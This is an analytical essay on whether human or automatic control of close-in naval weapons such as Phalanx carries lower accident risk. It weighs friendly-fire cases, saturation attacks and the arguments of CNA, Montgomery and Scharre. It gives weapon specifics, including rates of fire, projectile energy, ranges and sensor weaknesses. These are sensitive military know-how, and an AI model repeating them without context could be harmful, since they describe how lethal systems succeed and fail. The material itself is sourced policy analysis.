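# Human or automatic control of close-in weapon systems, and which carries the lower risk of accidents

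## How close-in weapons work and who decides to fire

A close-in weapon system is a short-range gun or missile mount that defends a ship or land base against missiles, aircraft and drones that have got past the outer defences, over the last few kilometres before impact. The most widespread example is Phalanx, a radar-guided American gun that first went to sea in 1980. In automatic mode, it fires when a target meets its criteria unless a person stops it. In manual mode, it finds and follows the target and recommends fire, but a person must give the order. Either mode can lead to unintended deaths. An automatic gun may fire on a friendly aircraft before anyone notices the mistake, and a sailor who must approve each shot may still be deciding when a real missile arrives. Which mode carries the lower risk of accidents depends a good deal on what the weapon measures, how fast it acts and when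 a person can still change the outcome.

Western navies began working seriously on the problem of anti-ship missiles after Egyptian boats used them to sink the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. Most of the effort went into electronic countermeasures and defensive missiles, according to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, but the early ship-launched Sea Sparrow missiles were crude, and the US Navy also ordered a gun as a last resort. Long-range missiles, jamming and decoys form the outer layers of a ship's defence, and the gun engages whatever gets past them. *MK 15* (2021), the US Navy's public fact file on Phalanx, describes the system as an inner layer against missiles, aircraft and small craft that "have penetrated other fleet defenses". By then the target is seconds from the hull. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes the whole class as a way to respond automatically,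 faster than humans can react.

Phalanx is also unusually self-contained. The gun, two radars and the fire-control computer share one mount of about six tonnes, which needs little from the ship except power, cooling water and course information. That made it easy to install on almost any vessel, including supply ships with few sensors of their own. It also means that, without outside input, the mount evaluates a contact using only what its own sensors can measure.

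### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins when the search radar sweeps the surroundings and gives the computer each contact's bearing, range, speed, heading and height. A small missile's echo is hard to distinguish from the much stronger echoes of waves, rain and land, which radar engineers call clutter. The radar separates them by comparing the phase of echoes from pulse to pulse, which stays nearly constant for a stationary object but shifts for a moving one because of the Doppler effect. Designers use statistical models of clutter to keep the radar sensitive enough to detect a small, fast target without raising false alarms.

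Those models can be badly wrong. *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* (Rzemien and Roulette, 1997), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advised the Navy on the radar, describes raw echoes recorded from an island about 3.6 km away. The design model predicted that land at that distance would not overload the receiver, but it did. Later measurements showed that the model had underestimated land echoes by at least a factor of ten. An overloaded receiver suppresses weak signals, including the echo from a small missile. The finding concerns an early design, since the manufacturer used the laboratory's results to set the receiver's gain for the production version, but it illustrates how a weapon that performs well over open water can do worse near a coast.

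The computer then tests whether the contact is a threat. According to public accounts of the gun, a contact must meet three conditions. It must be approaching the ship; the computer discards anything moving away. It must be able to hit the ship, so if it is not heading straight in, the computer works out from its heading and speed whether it could still turn into the ship. Its speed must also lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within the system's limits. The Navy's fact file and General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2017), the gun maker's data sheet, both list "evaluation" among the mount's functions without giving the criteria, so the three conditions are best taken as a fair outline of a longer and partly secret procedure.

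All three concern motion, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can satisfy them all. Radar can also mismeasure motion. According to Naval Gazing, a helicopter's rotor blades could cause the original search radar to register the helicopter as a much faster aircraft, a problem that a later radar fixed.

The test does not consider who owns the contact. Friendly military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a method known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but Phalanx reportedly does not use it. The plainest source for this is a footnote in Naval Gazing. The Navy's fact file and the gun maker's sheet don't mention IFF, which leaves the point open. A US Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, offers some indirect support. It lists IFF equipment as an input to a separate computer network, the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines IFF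 replies with tracks from several radars and connects to Phalanx as one of several weapons. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a page in an online reference on naval guns, adds that the first two generations of the gun had no link to that network and that a basic link came only with the version called Block 1A. The footnote is probably right about the gun on its own, but on a ship with the network, IFF information can still reach the firing decision through that network.

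Once a contact passes, the mount swings towards it at up to about 115 degrees a second and the tracking radar takes over, with a much narrower view and far more precise measurements than the first radar. If several contacts pass at once, Block 1 guns in automatic mode rank the first six, at a distance that NavWeaps puts at about 9 km, and engage at about 3.6 km. Naval Gazing gives 5.5 km for detection and 1.8 km for firing, figures that seem to fit the first version. All published distances are approximate. The versions differ, and much of the information is secret. An older Navy fact file on GulfLINK, a US military website about the 1991 Gulf War, lists the range only as "Classified".

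The tracking radar follows the target until the computer estimates that the chance of a hit is highest. The gun then opens fire if the system is in automatic mode, or the panel displays a recommendation to fire if it is in manual mode.

During the burst, the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer calculates how far from the target the rounds will pass and adjusts the aim to reduce that distance to zero. According to Naval Gazing, this technique, called closed-loop spotting, increases lethality by an estimated factor of ten. The gun also scatters its rounds deliberately to compensate for pointing errors (National Research Council, *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense*, 2001), so many of them miss even in a successful burst.

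The computer then assesses whether it has killed the target, and stops firing. The first version could fire continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, and Block 1 matched burst length to the type of target, which saves ammunition. After it stops firing, the mount goes back to searching. Wreckage still falling towards the ship may pass the threat test again, as a shot-down drone did in a fatal exercise in 1989.

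### What a burst carries

Against missiles and aircraft the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second; the Navy gives a slower 3,000 a minute for small boats. Northrop Grumman's *20mm x 102mm Suite of Ammunition* (2023), a brochure from one of the makers of the ammunition, gives the current round, the Mk 244, a muzzle velocity of 1,100 m/s and a projectile mass of 127 g. The energy of one projectile as it leaves the barrel is then

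½ × 0.127 kg × (1,100 m/s)² ≈ 77,000 joules,

or about that of a 1.5-tonne car at 36 km/h. One second of fire, 75 rounds, carries about 5.8 million joules, the energy of a 20-tonne lorry at 86 km/h.

The mass is the least certain number in this calculation. The brochure also gives it as 1,535 grains, which would be only 99 g, but that figure is also listed for another round in the same table and looks like a copying error. ATK's *Medium Caliber Ammunition Checklist*, an older manufacturer's sheet, gives about 1,950 grains for the Mk 244, or 126 g. NavWeaps lists 150 g, which would raise the energy to 91,000 joules. The cutaway drawing in General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *20MM MK244 MOD O APDS* (2024) shows the tungsten dart that does the damage inside a plastic sleeve, with an aluminium pusher behind it. The sleeve drops off soon after leaving the muzzle and never reaches the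 target, and air drag reduces the energy further. The calculation therefore gives the right order of magnitude at the muzzle and an upper bound further out.

The gun's effective and maximum ranges matter as much for accidents as the energy. NavWeaps gives an effective range of about 1.5 km and a maximum of about 5.5 km with the barrels raised to 45 degrees. The naval darts contain no explosive and do not self-destruct, so a round that misses keeps going until it hits the sea or something else. Stray rounds may therefore reach a friendly ship well beyond the distance at which the gun can reliably hit a missile.

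Even without drag, a dart takes about 1.35 seconds to cover the effective range. The gun fires a hundred more in that time, so an operator who waits to see the first hit before judging the shot has already fired them. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire. Reloading takes a little under five minutes on the later versions and took 10 to 30 minutes on the first. A burst at a harmless target therefore also leaves fewer rounds for the next real missile.

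### Manual and automatic mode

The crew operates the gun from either a local panel or a remote one in the ship's Combat Information Center, the room where the crew tracks what is around the ship. According to the Navy's training text, the system in manual mode does everything up to the shot. When it identifies a target as a threat, the panel shows a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator decides whether to fire. The operator therefore acts only after the radar and the threat test have classed the contact as hostile. To have good reason not to fire, the operator needs information that the gun's radars do not provide: an IFF reply seen on another console, a radio call, a known flight plan, or a view of the target.

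Newer guns have cameras that show the operator the target. Phalanx Block 1B, the version now on all US Navy ships that carry Phalanx, has an infrared camera beside the radar dome. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that such cameras let a person identify a target by eye, which helps avoid friendly fire. The cameras were meant mainly for use against small attack boats. The operator finds the boat on camera, and the gun fires bursts of 50 rounds, with pauses to see the effect.

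In automatic mode, the computer program selects the target and engages it until it is destroyed. The operator can break off the engagement with a manual override. The practical difference from manual mode is that the weapon fires even if the operator does nothing.

A human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire without that person's order, as in manual mode. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon fires by itself but the person watches and can stop it, as in automatic mode with someone at the panel. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene once the weapon is running, either because it has no override or because no one is there to use it. Some writers also use "out of the loop" when a supervisor has an override but too little time to use it, so the line between "on" and "out of" the loop depends on the time available as well as the weapon's design.

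Official language is looser. The National Research Council describes the automatic fire control of the Sea Sparrow missile as "manned only to intervene", which is a good description of a human on the loop, and uses "man-in-the-loop" for Phalanx's infrared camera. The gun's maker calls Phalanx "completely autonomous", but this refers to the functions the mount can perform without help from the ship, not to whether the crew has allowed it to fire.

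A single mount can be under manual and automatic control at once. While an operator fires on a boat by hand, the search radar keeps looking for missiles and, according to Naval Gazing, the mount is ready to shoot them down automatically. On ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, the decision to fire can be made through that network rather than at the mount. The network can either show its operators a "recommend engage" display or fire the connected weapons itself.

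In automatic mode, people still make many decisions, but they make them earlier and about kinds of target in general. They decide whether the gun is off, in standby or live, and which mode it is in. They also set the minimum and maximum target speeds, which determine whether a slow aircraft, for example, can count as a target. A low minimum lets the gun engage slow drones, but also friendly helicopters. The designers and shipyard fix the arc the gun can cover, since the mount turns only about 150 degrees to either side. A crew might also want to block fire in the direction of a friendly ship, but neither the Navy's fact file nor its training text describes how Phalanx handles such restrictions.

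According to NavWeaps, the early mounts had a standard crew of three sailors, while later versions may have a single person at a monitoring station. If that person also has to judge every engagement in manual mode and several missiles arrive at once, some engagements will have to wait for a decision.

### Other close-in weapons

Like Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper has radars and a rotary gun on one mount and an automatic sequence from search to kill, but it fires heavier 30 mm rounds. The arguments about modes apply to it with little change.

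The Rolling Airframe Missile, which many larger American ships carry, weighs 74 kg and has a 9.5 kg warhead. The National Research Council gives its best intercept distance as 0.8 to 5 km, or 3 to 10 seconds of flight. A variant called SeaRAM puts eleven of these missiles on a mount with Phalanx's radar and control system. The original missile is "fire and forget", which means it homes on the target's radio emissions and then on its heat, with no guidance from the ship. A gun crew that sees its error can stop the burst halfway, but a crew using this missile cannot change its mind after launch.

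On land, the same gun defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. The US Army asked for such a system in 2004 and had the first two in Iraq by May 2005, mounted on trailers with their own generators. The system is called Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar, or C-RAM. Separate radars detect the incoming shell and calculate where it came from. The system then sets off strobe lights to warn people to take cover and authorizes the gun to fire.

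The main safety change in the land version is its ammunition. Rounds that miss over a town come down on houses, so the gun fires explosive shells that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. NavWeaps lists a flight time of 3.69 seconds for one of these rounds, the M940, to its useful limit of 2 km against mortar shells, and the ammunition brochure lists a tracer burn time of at least 3.8 seconds. The shell therefore has time to reach its target and should destroy itself soon afterwards if it misses. This protects people under the line of fire whichever mode the gun is in, but it does not protect a friendly aircraft that the gun has mistaken for a target.

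### Three kinds of accident

A wrongful engagement is shooting at something the weapon should not have fired at, such as a friendly aircraft. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real threat, or firing too late. A malfunction is a fault in the gun, ammunition, software or sensors that makes the weapon fire, aim or stop in a way its designers and crew did not intend.

One event can belong to two of these categories. If the gun jams while a missile is coming in, the malfunction causes a missed engagement. This is a realistic case because, according to NavWeaps, the Mk 244 round, whose centre of gravity differs from that of its predecessor, tended to dent its case in the feed mechanism and jam the gun. A wrongful engagement can happen without any malfunction. If a friendly jet meets all three conditions of the threat test and the gun shoots it down, every component has worked as designed,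 and repairing the gun would not prevent it from happening again.

A gun can hit a missile too late to protect the ship. If the missile breaks up close to the ship, the wreckage keeps its speed, and debris and burning fuel can reach the deck. According to Naval Gazing, the original specification for Phalanx required it to stop missiles at least 230 yards (about 210 m) out. If the order to fire comes a second or two after the gun's recommendation, the gun may still hit the missile, but too close for the ship to be safe.

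A comparison of risk between human and automatic control has to count missed engagements as well as wrongful ones, because the choice of mode can cause or prevent deaths from both. Missed engagements are not usually called accidents. The enemy does the killing, the navy records a combat loss, and the moral responsibility is plainly different from that of a crew that shoots down its own pilot. But if only wrongful engagements counted, a gun that was never switched on would rank as the safest. The frigate USS Stark lost 37 sailors to two Iraqi missiles in 1987 while her Phalanx was in standby. Naval Gazing attributes that setting to the risk of the gun attacking something it should not.

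For the same reason, the comparison should exclude missiles too fast or too agile for the gun, since they would have got through in either mode. It should count the cases where only one mode would have fired in time, and those where only one would have fired on friendly forces.

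## The case for automatic fire

Supporters of automatic fire argue that a person at the trigger costs lives in two ways, by shooting at friends and by failing to shoot at missiles in time. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A missile that has passed the outer defences arrives faster than people can reliably judge what it is.
2. Stress, fatigue and expectation make people err in both directions.
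3. A fixed rule responds to the same measurements in the same way each time, so engineers can test it before a crew depends on it.
4. One missed missile can kill many people.
5. Automatic fire can therefore lower the total number of lives lost.

This argument leaves out how often missiles arrive and how often friendly aircraft fly where the gun could misidentify them as missiles. A ship that meets no missile in twenty years gains nothing from firing faster, but it risks a wrongful engagement every day the gun is live. The argument can therefore support either the strong claim that automatic fire is safer in general or the narrower claim that it is safer when an attack is likely and few friendly aircraft are nearby.

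### Time and human error

Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues in *Trust in the Machine* (2019) that policy-makers who insist on human judgement assume crews have more time than they now do. She opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze as it passes a Chinese-held reef. The ship's Aegis system, which controls longer-range missiles, is set to wait for an operator's permission, as she says is standard in peacetime. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship is lost. The story illustrates her argument but isn't evidence for it, because she chose the warning time herself.

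In January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came close to hitting the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea, and the ship used its Phalanx against it. Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that the missile came as near as one mile. According to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a defence official would not say why the ship had used the gun when it carried longer-range weapons. It is also unclear from the official's account whether the gun fired automatically or on an order. The incident shows that a missile can get within about a mile of a modern destroyer, but it is little help in deciding whether the gun should then fire automatically or on an order.

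The other Red Sea figure comes from a sponsored post in Breaking Defense (2025), illustrated with Lockheed Martin pictures. According to the post, the crew of USS Carney had less than a minute to spot, identify and decide on a target during volleys of ballistic missiles. This is a vendor's claim about longer-range defence, and the time is much longer than in Montgomery's story.

The premise that people err in both directions has better evidence. For *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed serving and retired officers about the fighting against the Houthis. A former destroyer captain described "leaders", long radar streaks that look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. He said crews discard them as clutter so often that they could discard a real missile. He also warned that a drone may appear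 at the same bearing and range as a returning jet, and that the watch team or the radar may then swap the two tracks, putting the jet at risk. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during a Houthi attack on its carrier group. That case involved longer-range air defence, and investigators were still examining it when the article appeared.

Sceptics can cite another of the officers, Bradley Martin, now retired. He told Ziezulewicz that ships in the Red Sea had carried out far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous fifty, and had mostly handled them correctly. He did not separate the engagements by mode, and close-in fire can only have been a small part of them. Still, people under the strain that the argument describes seem to have been right most of the time. Some of the errors also start in the radar picture, so automatic fire would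 be subject to them too.

### A rule that engineers can test

Phalanx identifies threats by their measured motion, so a given speed and heading should produce the same result in the first hour of a watch and in the last. Engineers can check this ashore. Kunstmann describes how the Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren adapted a simulation program to plan, run and evaluate live firings of close-in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive governing such weapons in the United States, requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. These tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or request the operator's input.

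A correction to a machine also lasts. After the manufacturer adjusted Phalanx's receiver for land echoes, every production gun benefited. But crews have to relearn each lesson as their members change. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it was "a miracle" if one team stayed together from basic training through deployment.

Opponents of autonomous weapons concentrate on this premise. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive's definition of failure lists software errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations among the causes. Testers can only try the situations they think of, and an enemy has reason to look for the others. An error in a consistent rule will also recur on every ship that uses it. However, the directive's list begins with human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so it doesn't by itself favour manual control.

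A government may also want to shorten testing to save time. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered faster military use of AI and, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary opposing any revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text. If it does cut testing, there will be less reason to trust a fixed rule in any weapon fielded under the new procedure. The change would matter less for Phalanx, which has been in service for decades, but only as long as crews maintain it. The former destroyer captain listed a misaligned Phalanx among the ways a ship might be hit.

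### What a mistake costs

The hardest premise to dispute is that one missed missile can kill many people. USS Stark lost 37 sailors, while a fighter carries one or two people. Emirates 24/7's *4,500 Rounds Per Minute* (2026) puts the crew of the carrier USS George H.W. Bush at 6,000.

The harm from a wrongful engagement is hard to predict and may extend well beyond the loss of a fighter's crew. The aircraft may be an airliner, like the one the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Montgomery, who favours more automation, concedes that an accidental shot near China could bring the United States and China closer to war. According to his office, Senator Gallego asked in his letter whether the department had assessed the risk that adversaries might deliberately cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons so that allies withdraw basing and overflight rights. These risks don't reduce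 the harm from failing to stop a missile, but they make it unsafe to assume that a wrongful engagement always does less harm.

### The CNA study

CNA (2018), a non-profit research organisation, makes the most developed argument against relying on a person to control firing, in a study carried out under a US government contract. The study addresses the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where many participants wanted a person to control each final decision to fire. CNA argues that the talks should aim to reduce inadvertent engagements (unintended attacks on civilians or on one's own side) and treat human control as one of several ways to do so.

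CNA starts with mistakes people have made in deciding to fire. In Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures moving rocks on a ridge and mistook something slung over one figure's back for a weapon. They killed one girl and wounded four others aged between 6 and 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles. In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts told the crew that children were present, but the soldiers who had to decide whether to strike were never told. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

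Friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy and suspected it was a friendly marking. Their controller assured them that no friendly forces were nearby, so they decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier.

These cases show convincingly that human control doesn't guarantee against mistakes, but they don't show that a machine would do better. CNA gives shares of casualties, which depend on how many people the enemy kills as well as on how often one's own side errs. It gives no error rate per decision for people or machines. Most of the cases come from ground combat, where the task was to tell civilians from fighters. Haste was not always to blame. In Uruzgan there were hours to decide, and the failure was in passing on what the analysts knew.

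The one case from air defence counts partly against both human and automatic control. On 2 April 2003 a battery of Patriot missiles, a longer-range system, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. An early-warning aircraft had reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot classed it first as unknown and then as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the firing units to "operate" without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later. CNA includes this among examples of fallible human judgement, and the operator did make an error, but the system misidentified the jet and fired automatically.

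CNA's more useful point about the Patriot case is that several things had gone wrong earlier. Planners had set up no corridors for returning aircraft. The early-warning aircraft and the battery did not work towards a common picture of the sky, and the battery did not pass its firing decisions to a higher command that might have known more. Correcting any of these failures could have saved the pilot without changing who fired the missile.

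The study finds the same pattern in Afghanistan. From 2009, the international force there worked out what normal civilian activity looked like before an operation and placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in the force's own casualties. CNA also cites an analysis in which drone strikes caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution cameras and human operators. It attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information.

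CNA derives from this what it calls a safety net of specific precautions, policy and testing. Several of its measures apply before anyone has to decide whether to fire: legal review of new weapons, national rules on buying and using them, tests suited to systems whose behaviour may change, and planning that takes account of who else is in the area. When deciding whether to fire, forces should wait if possible, look again for civilians, and consider that the target may be something else. Afterwards, they should learn from each incident and compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. There is hardly any time to wait when using a close-in gun, so for Phalanx nearly all of the safety net has to be in place before the missile appears.

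CNA regards air defence as one of the easier settings for autonomy because civilians are rarely present and missiles are comparatively easy to distinguish. It says that identifying supersonic sea-skimming missiles automatically would improve the defence against them, but warns that the risk to friendly aircraft remains. It also says that if autonomous weapons proved to have a lower rate of inadvertent engagements than human-controlled ones, the law of war might even oblige states to use them as a precaution. That lower rate is far from established, and CNA calls for the comparison but does not make it in the study.

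Many governments would not accept casualty rates as the only test. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. That requirement concerns how the decision is made, so a lower death toll alone would not satisfy it. Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and it may allow an automatic gun that a person supervises from a control panel.

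### What navies say

Official justifications of the automatic mode are short, and nearly all concern speed. Kunstmann's article justifies automation by the limits of human reaction time. In it, Nicholas Fronzo, the Aegis programme director at Dahlgren, puts "fast reaction time" first among five aims for a ship's defence, and values Phalanx because it can work independently of the rest of the ship's defences.

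The directive on autonomous weapons reflects the same reasoning. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives this review for weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets, meaning objects. The exception dates from 2012, when the Department explicitly barred such weapons from selecting humans as targets. It amounts to an official judgement that the automatic mode is acceptable in these circumstances. The directive gives no accident figures to support that judgement and does not specify when a captain should switch the mode on.

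A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that the human judgement that matters is the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. It adds that talk of a "loop" suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. On this view, a captain who puts Phalanx in automatic mode has already exercised human control.

Statements from the Gulf in 2026 add little to the case for automatic fire. A March article in Emirates 24/7, relaying a report by the broadcaster WION, says people are often too slow to respond to missiles flying at Mach 3 and calls the gun vital against swarms of boats and drones. It cites no trial or navy official.

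### Saturation attacks

The argument from time is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. Suppose n missiles arrive together, the gun needs g seconds to destroy each one, and an operator needs t seconds to approve firing at each. In automatic mode the gun finishes after n × g seconds. In manual mode the operator can judge the next missile while the gun fires at the previous one, so if t is no greater than g, the gun finishes only t seconds later than in automatic mode. If t is greater than g, the gun has to wait for the operator before each missile, and the delay grows with the number of missiles, to n × (t − g) + g seconds.

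If six missiles attack and each takes three seconds of gunfire to destroy, an operator who needs two seconds per decision delays the last kill by two seconds, and one who needs four seconds delays it by nine. These figures are only illustrative, and they are based on every decision taking the same time. That seems unlikely from the former destroyer captain's account. He said that sorting out a couple of aircraft is hard, and that sorting out fifteen together with missiles and drones is "very, very hard".

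Automatic fire does not remove the gun's limits. Firing at six missiles for three seconds each would use 18 of the roughly 21 seconds of fire in a Phalanx magazine. A much larger salvo would defeat the gun in either mode, so automatic fire has the advantage only against salvos that are too fast for the operator but within the gun's capacity.

### Who holds the strong claim and who the narrow one

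Montgomery comes closest to the strong claim. She expects autonomous systems to improve both a ship's self-defence and its compliance with the law of war, particularly when time is short, but only if people can learn to trust them. CNA does not go that far. It argues that having a person at the trigger is not enough, and would introduce autonomy first where targets are easy to tell apart. The Department of Defense's position is close to the narrow claim because its exception depends on the kind of attack, although it doesn't mention friendly traffic.

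The narrow claim is also hard to apply, because a captain has to know when its conditions hold. Montgomery notes that the Navy trains crews to trust their own judgement in peacetime and the machine in war, but that ships now spend much of their time in places that are at neither peace nor war. Her fictional destroyer was in peacetime mode when the missiles came. Around a carrier, one condition can also hold without the other, since the heaviest attacks are likely to come when the carrier's own jets are in the air, as they were when Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18 during such an attack.

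The type of target may be a better guide to when to use automatic fire than the general level of danger. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile out of Yemen is easy to recognise by its origin and speed, whereas drones "just act like airplanes". A rule based on motion therefore has a good chance of identifying fast missiles correctly, but motion is much less useful for telling slow drones from aircraft.

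## The case for a human decision before each engagement

A threat test based on motion will sometimes classify a friendly aircraft as a missile. Supporters of manual mode generally admit that people make that mistake too. Their main worry is that an automatic gun will go on to apply the same faulty rule to the next aircraft, whereas an operator who has to approve every shot has a chance to notice that something is wrong before the second one.

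### How one error becomes many

Scharre (2016) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He considers only safety, not law or ethics. He grants that a machine may well outperform people under normal conditions, so his argument doesn't depend on people making fewer mistakes.

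A weapon fails, in his terms, when it behaves in a way its operators did not intend. The risk combines the chance of a failure with the damage the weapon can do before someone regains control, and multiplying the two gives a rough estimate. The damage depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long the operators take to step in. Human and automatic control differ in how long stepping in takes, because an automatic weapon keeps firing while the operators work out that something is wrong and decide what to do. If nobody can intervene, it may fire until the magazine is empty.

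Scharre illustrates this with two weapons that home on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that dives onto its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty recognition software, the Harpy would have far more time and space to come across a friendly radar. A reusable drone with several missiles would be worse, because it could repeat the mistake.

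The same reasoning applies to a gun. Suppose a fault makes the gun classify one type of friendly aircraft as a threat, and N of these aircraft come within range before the crew switches it off. If every burst hits, automatic mode loses N aircraft. In manual mode, let q be the chance that the operator recognises the first aircraft and holds fire. If the operator fires by mistake, that loss reveals the fault and no more aircraft are shot down, so the expected loss is 1 − q. With N = 5 and q = 0.5, automatic mode loses five aircraft and manual mode loses half an aircraft on average. With N = 1 and the same q, automatic mode loses one aircraft and manual mode still loses half an aircraft on average. If N = 1 and the operator accepts every recommendation, both modes lose one aircraft.

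### Faults shared across a fleet

Scharre argues that because guns of the same version run the same software, a military has to add up the possible damage from every weapon of that type in use at one time. He cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 where testing is most rigorous. Even at the lowest rate, a program of a million lines would contain 100 errors. Many may never cause trouble, but one that does can affect several guns at once. Scharre repeats a retired general's account, given on television, that eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line.

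People tend to err in different ways, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake. This is plausible but probably overstates how independent crews are. Operators in one navy train similarly, and in manual mode a shared software fault would give them all the same false recommendation. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an Army investigation criticised a whole community of crews for trusting their system without question.

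Phalanx mounts differ somewhat between ships, both in version and in the target speed limits that operators set. A shared fault would matter most within a single group of ships, where the guns face the same jamming and friendly traffic.

### Accidents that nobody foresees

Scharre doubts that better testing can be enough. He relies on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, his summary of the theory, Perrow looks at two properties of a system. Its interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when its steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, so that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. In a system with both properties, two or more small failures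 will occasionally combine in a way that no one anticipated. Perrow calls the resulting accident "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system, even though it may be very rare.

At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together. The operators could have handled any one of them by itself. Their instruments gave misleading readings, and following their training made matters worse. According to Scharre, the first failures and the automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open.

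Phalanx is clearly tightly coupled. It detects, tests, aims and fires within seconds, and a pause long enough to investigate an odd reading could let the missile through. It is harder to say whether Phalanx is complex in Perrow's sense. He counts weapon systems in general as complex, but a single mount with its own radars follows one sequence, which makes it closer to his example of a dam. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. Its parts affect one another in a simple, comprehensible order, and its accidents usually come from the failure of one component, which he regards as preventable. Connecting the mount to a network of other radars, IFF receivers and weapons adds the kind of interactions that worry him.

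An accident of this type might begin when a crew lowers the gun's minimum target speed so that it will engage slow drones. A helicopter then returns early, the message about its new schedule goes to the wrong console, its IFF transponder fails, and its rotor blades make it look faster than it is on an older radar. Each fault has a remedy and none would be fatal alone, but a designer could write a rule against the combination only after thinking of it.

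Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too quickly. Requiring approval separates one engagement from the next and restores some of the slack that tight coupling removes. In close-in defence, however, approval uses up some of the few seconds before impact. Perrow describes a similar conflict in organisations. Tightly coupled systems need fast, fixed responses under central control, but handling unexpected interactions takes judgement by the people closest to the equipment. He found no clear way to have both without massive redesign.

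The probability of a rare accident is also hard to estimate. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Even a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on each friendly aircraft it encounters would do so about a hundred times in a million encounters. A close-in gun encounters far fewer aircraft than a long-range missile battery, though one on a ship escorting a carrier may encounter them every day.

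### What a reliable crew needs

A rival school holds that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if they are set up for it. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on flight operations aboard American aircraft carriers. The carriers performed very well even though their crews were young and changed almost completely every 40 months or so. The researchers credited constant training, in which nearly everyone both teaches and learns, and a long period of practice before deployment. When one carrier cut that period by two weeks to save money, the risks to its people and equipment were visibly higher. Rank also counts for less while aircraft are moving. Even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flight operations without asking first if they see a danger, and superiors do not penalise a wrong call.

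A gun crew run this way would practise with false recommendations as well as real threats, and its operators could refuse to fire without fearing for their careers. But halting flight operations usually causes only a delay, while refusing to fire at a real missile may lead to the loss of the ship, so a navy can hardly forgive that refusal as readily. A crew this well trained would also supervise an automatic gun better, so the theory supports investing in crews more than it supports manual mode.

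The evidence for high-reliability theory doesn't come from gun crews. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original research covered subunits such as flight operations, which were not necessarily typical of the larger organisation, and weapons handling is a separate task on a carrier. Perrow, who is not a neutral party, says that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces and found high-reliability theory inadequate.

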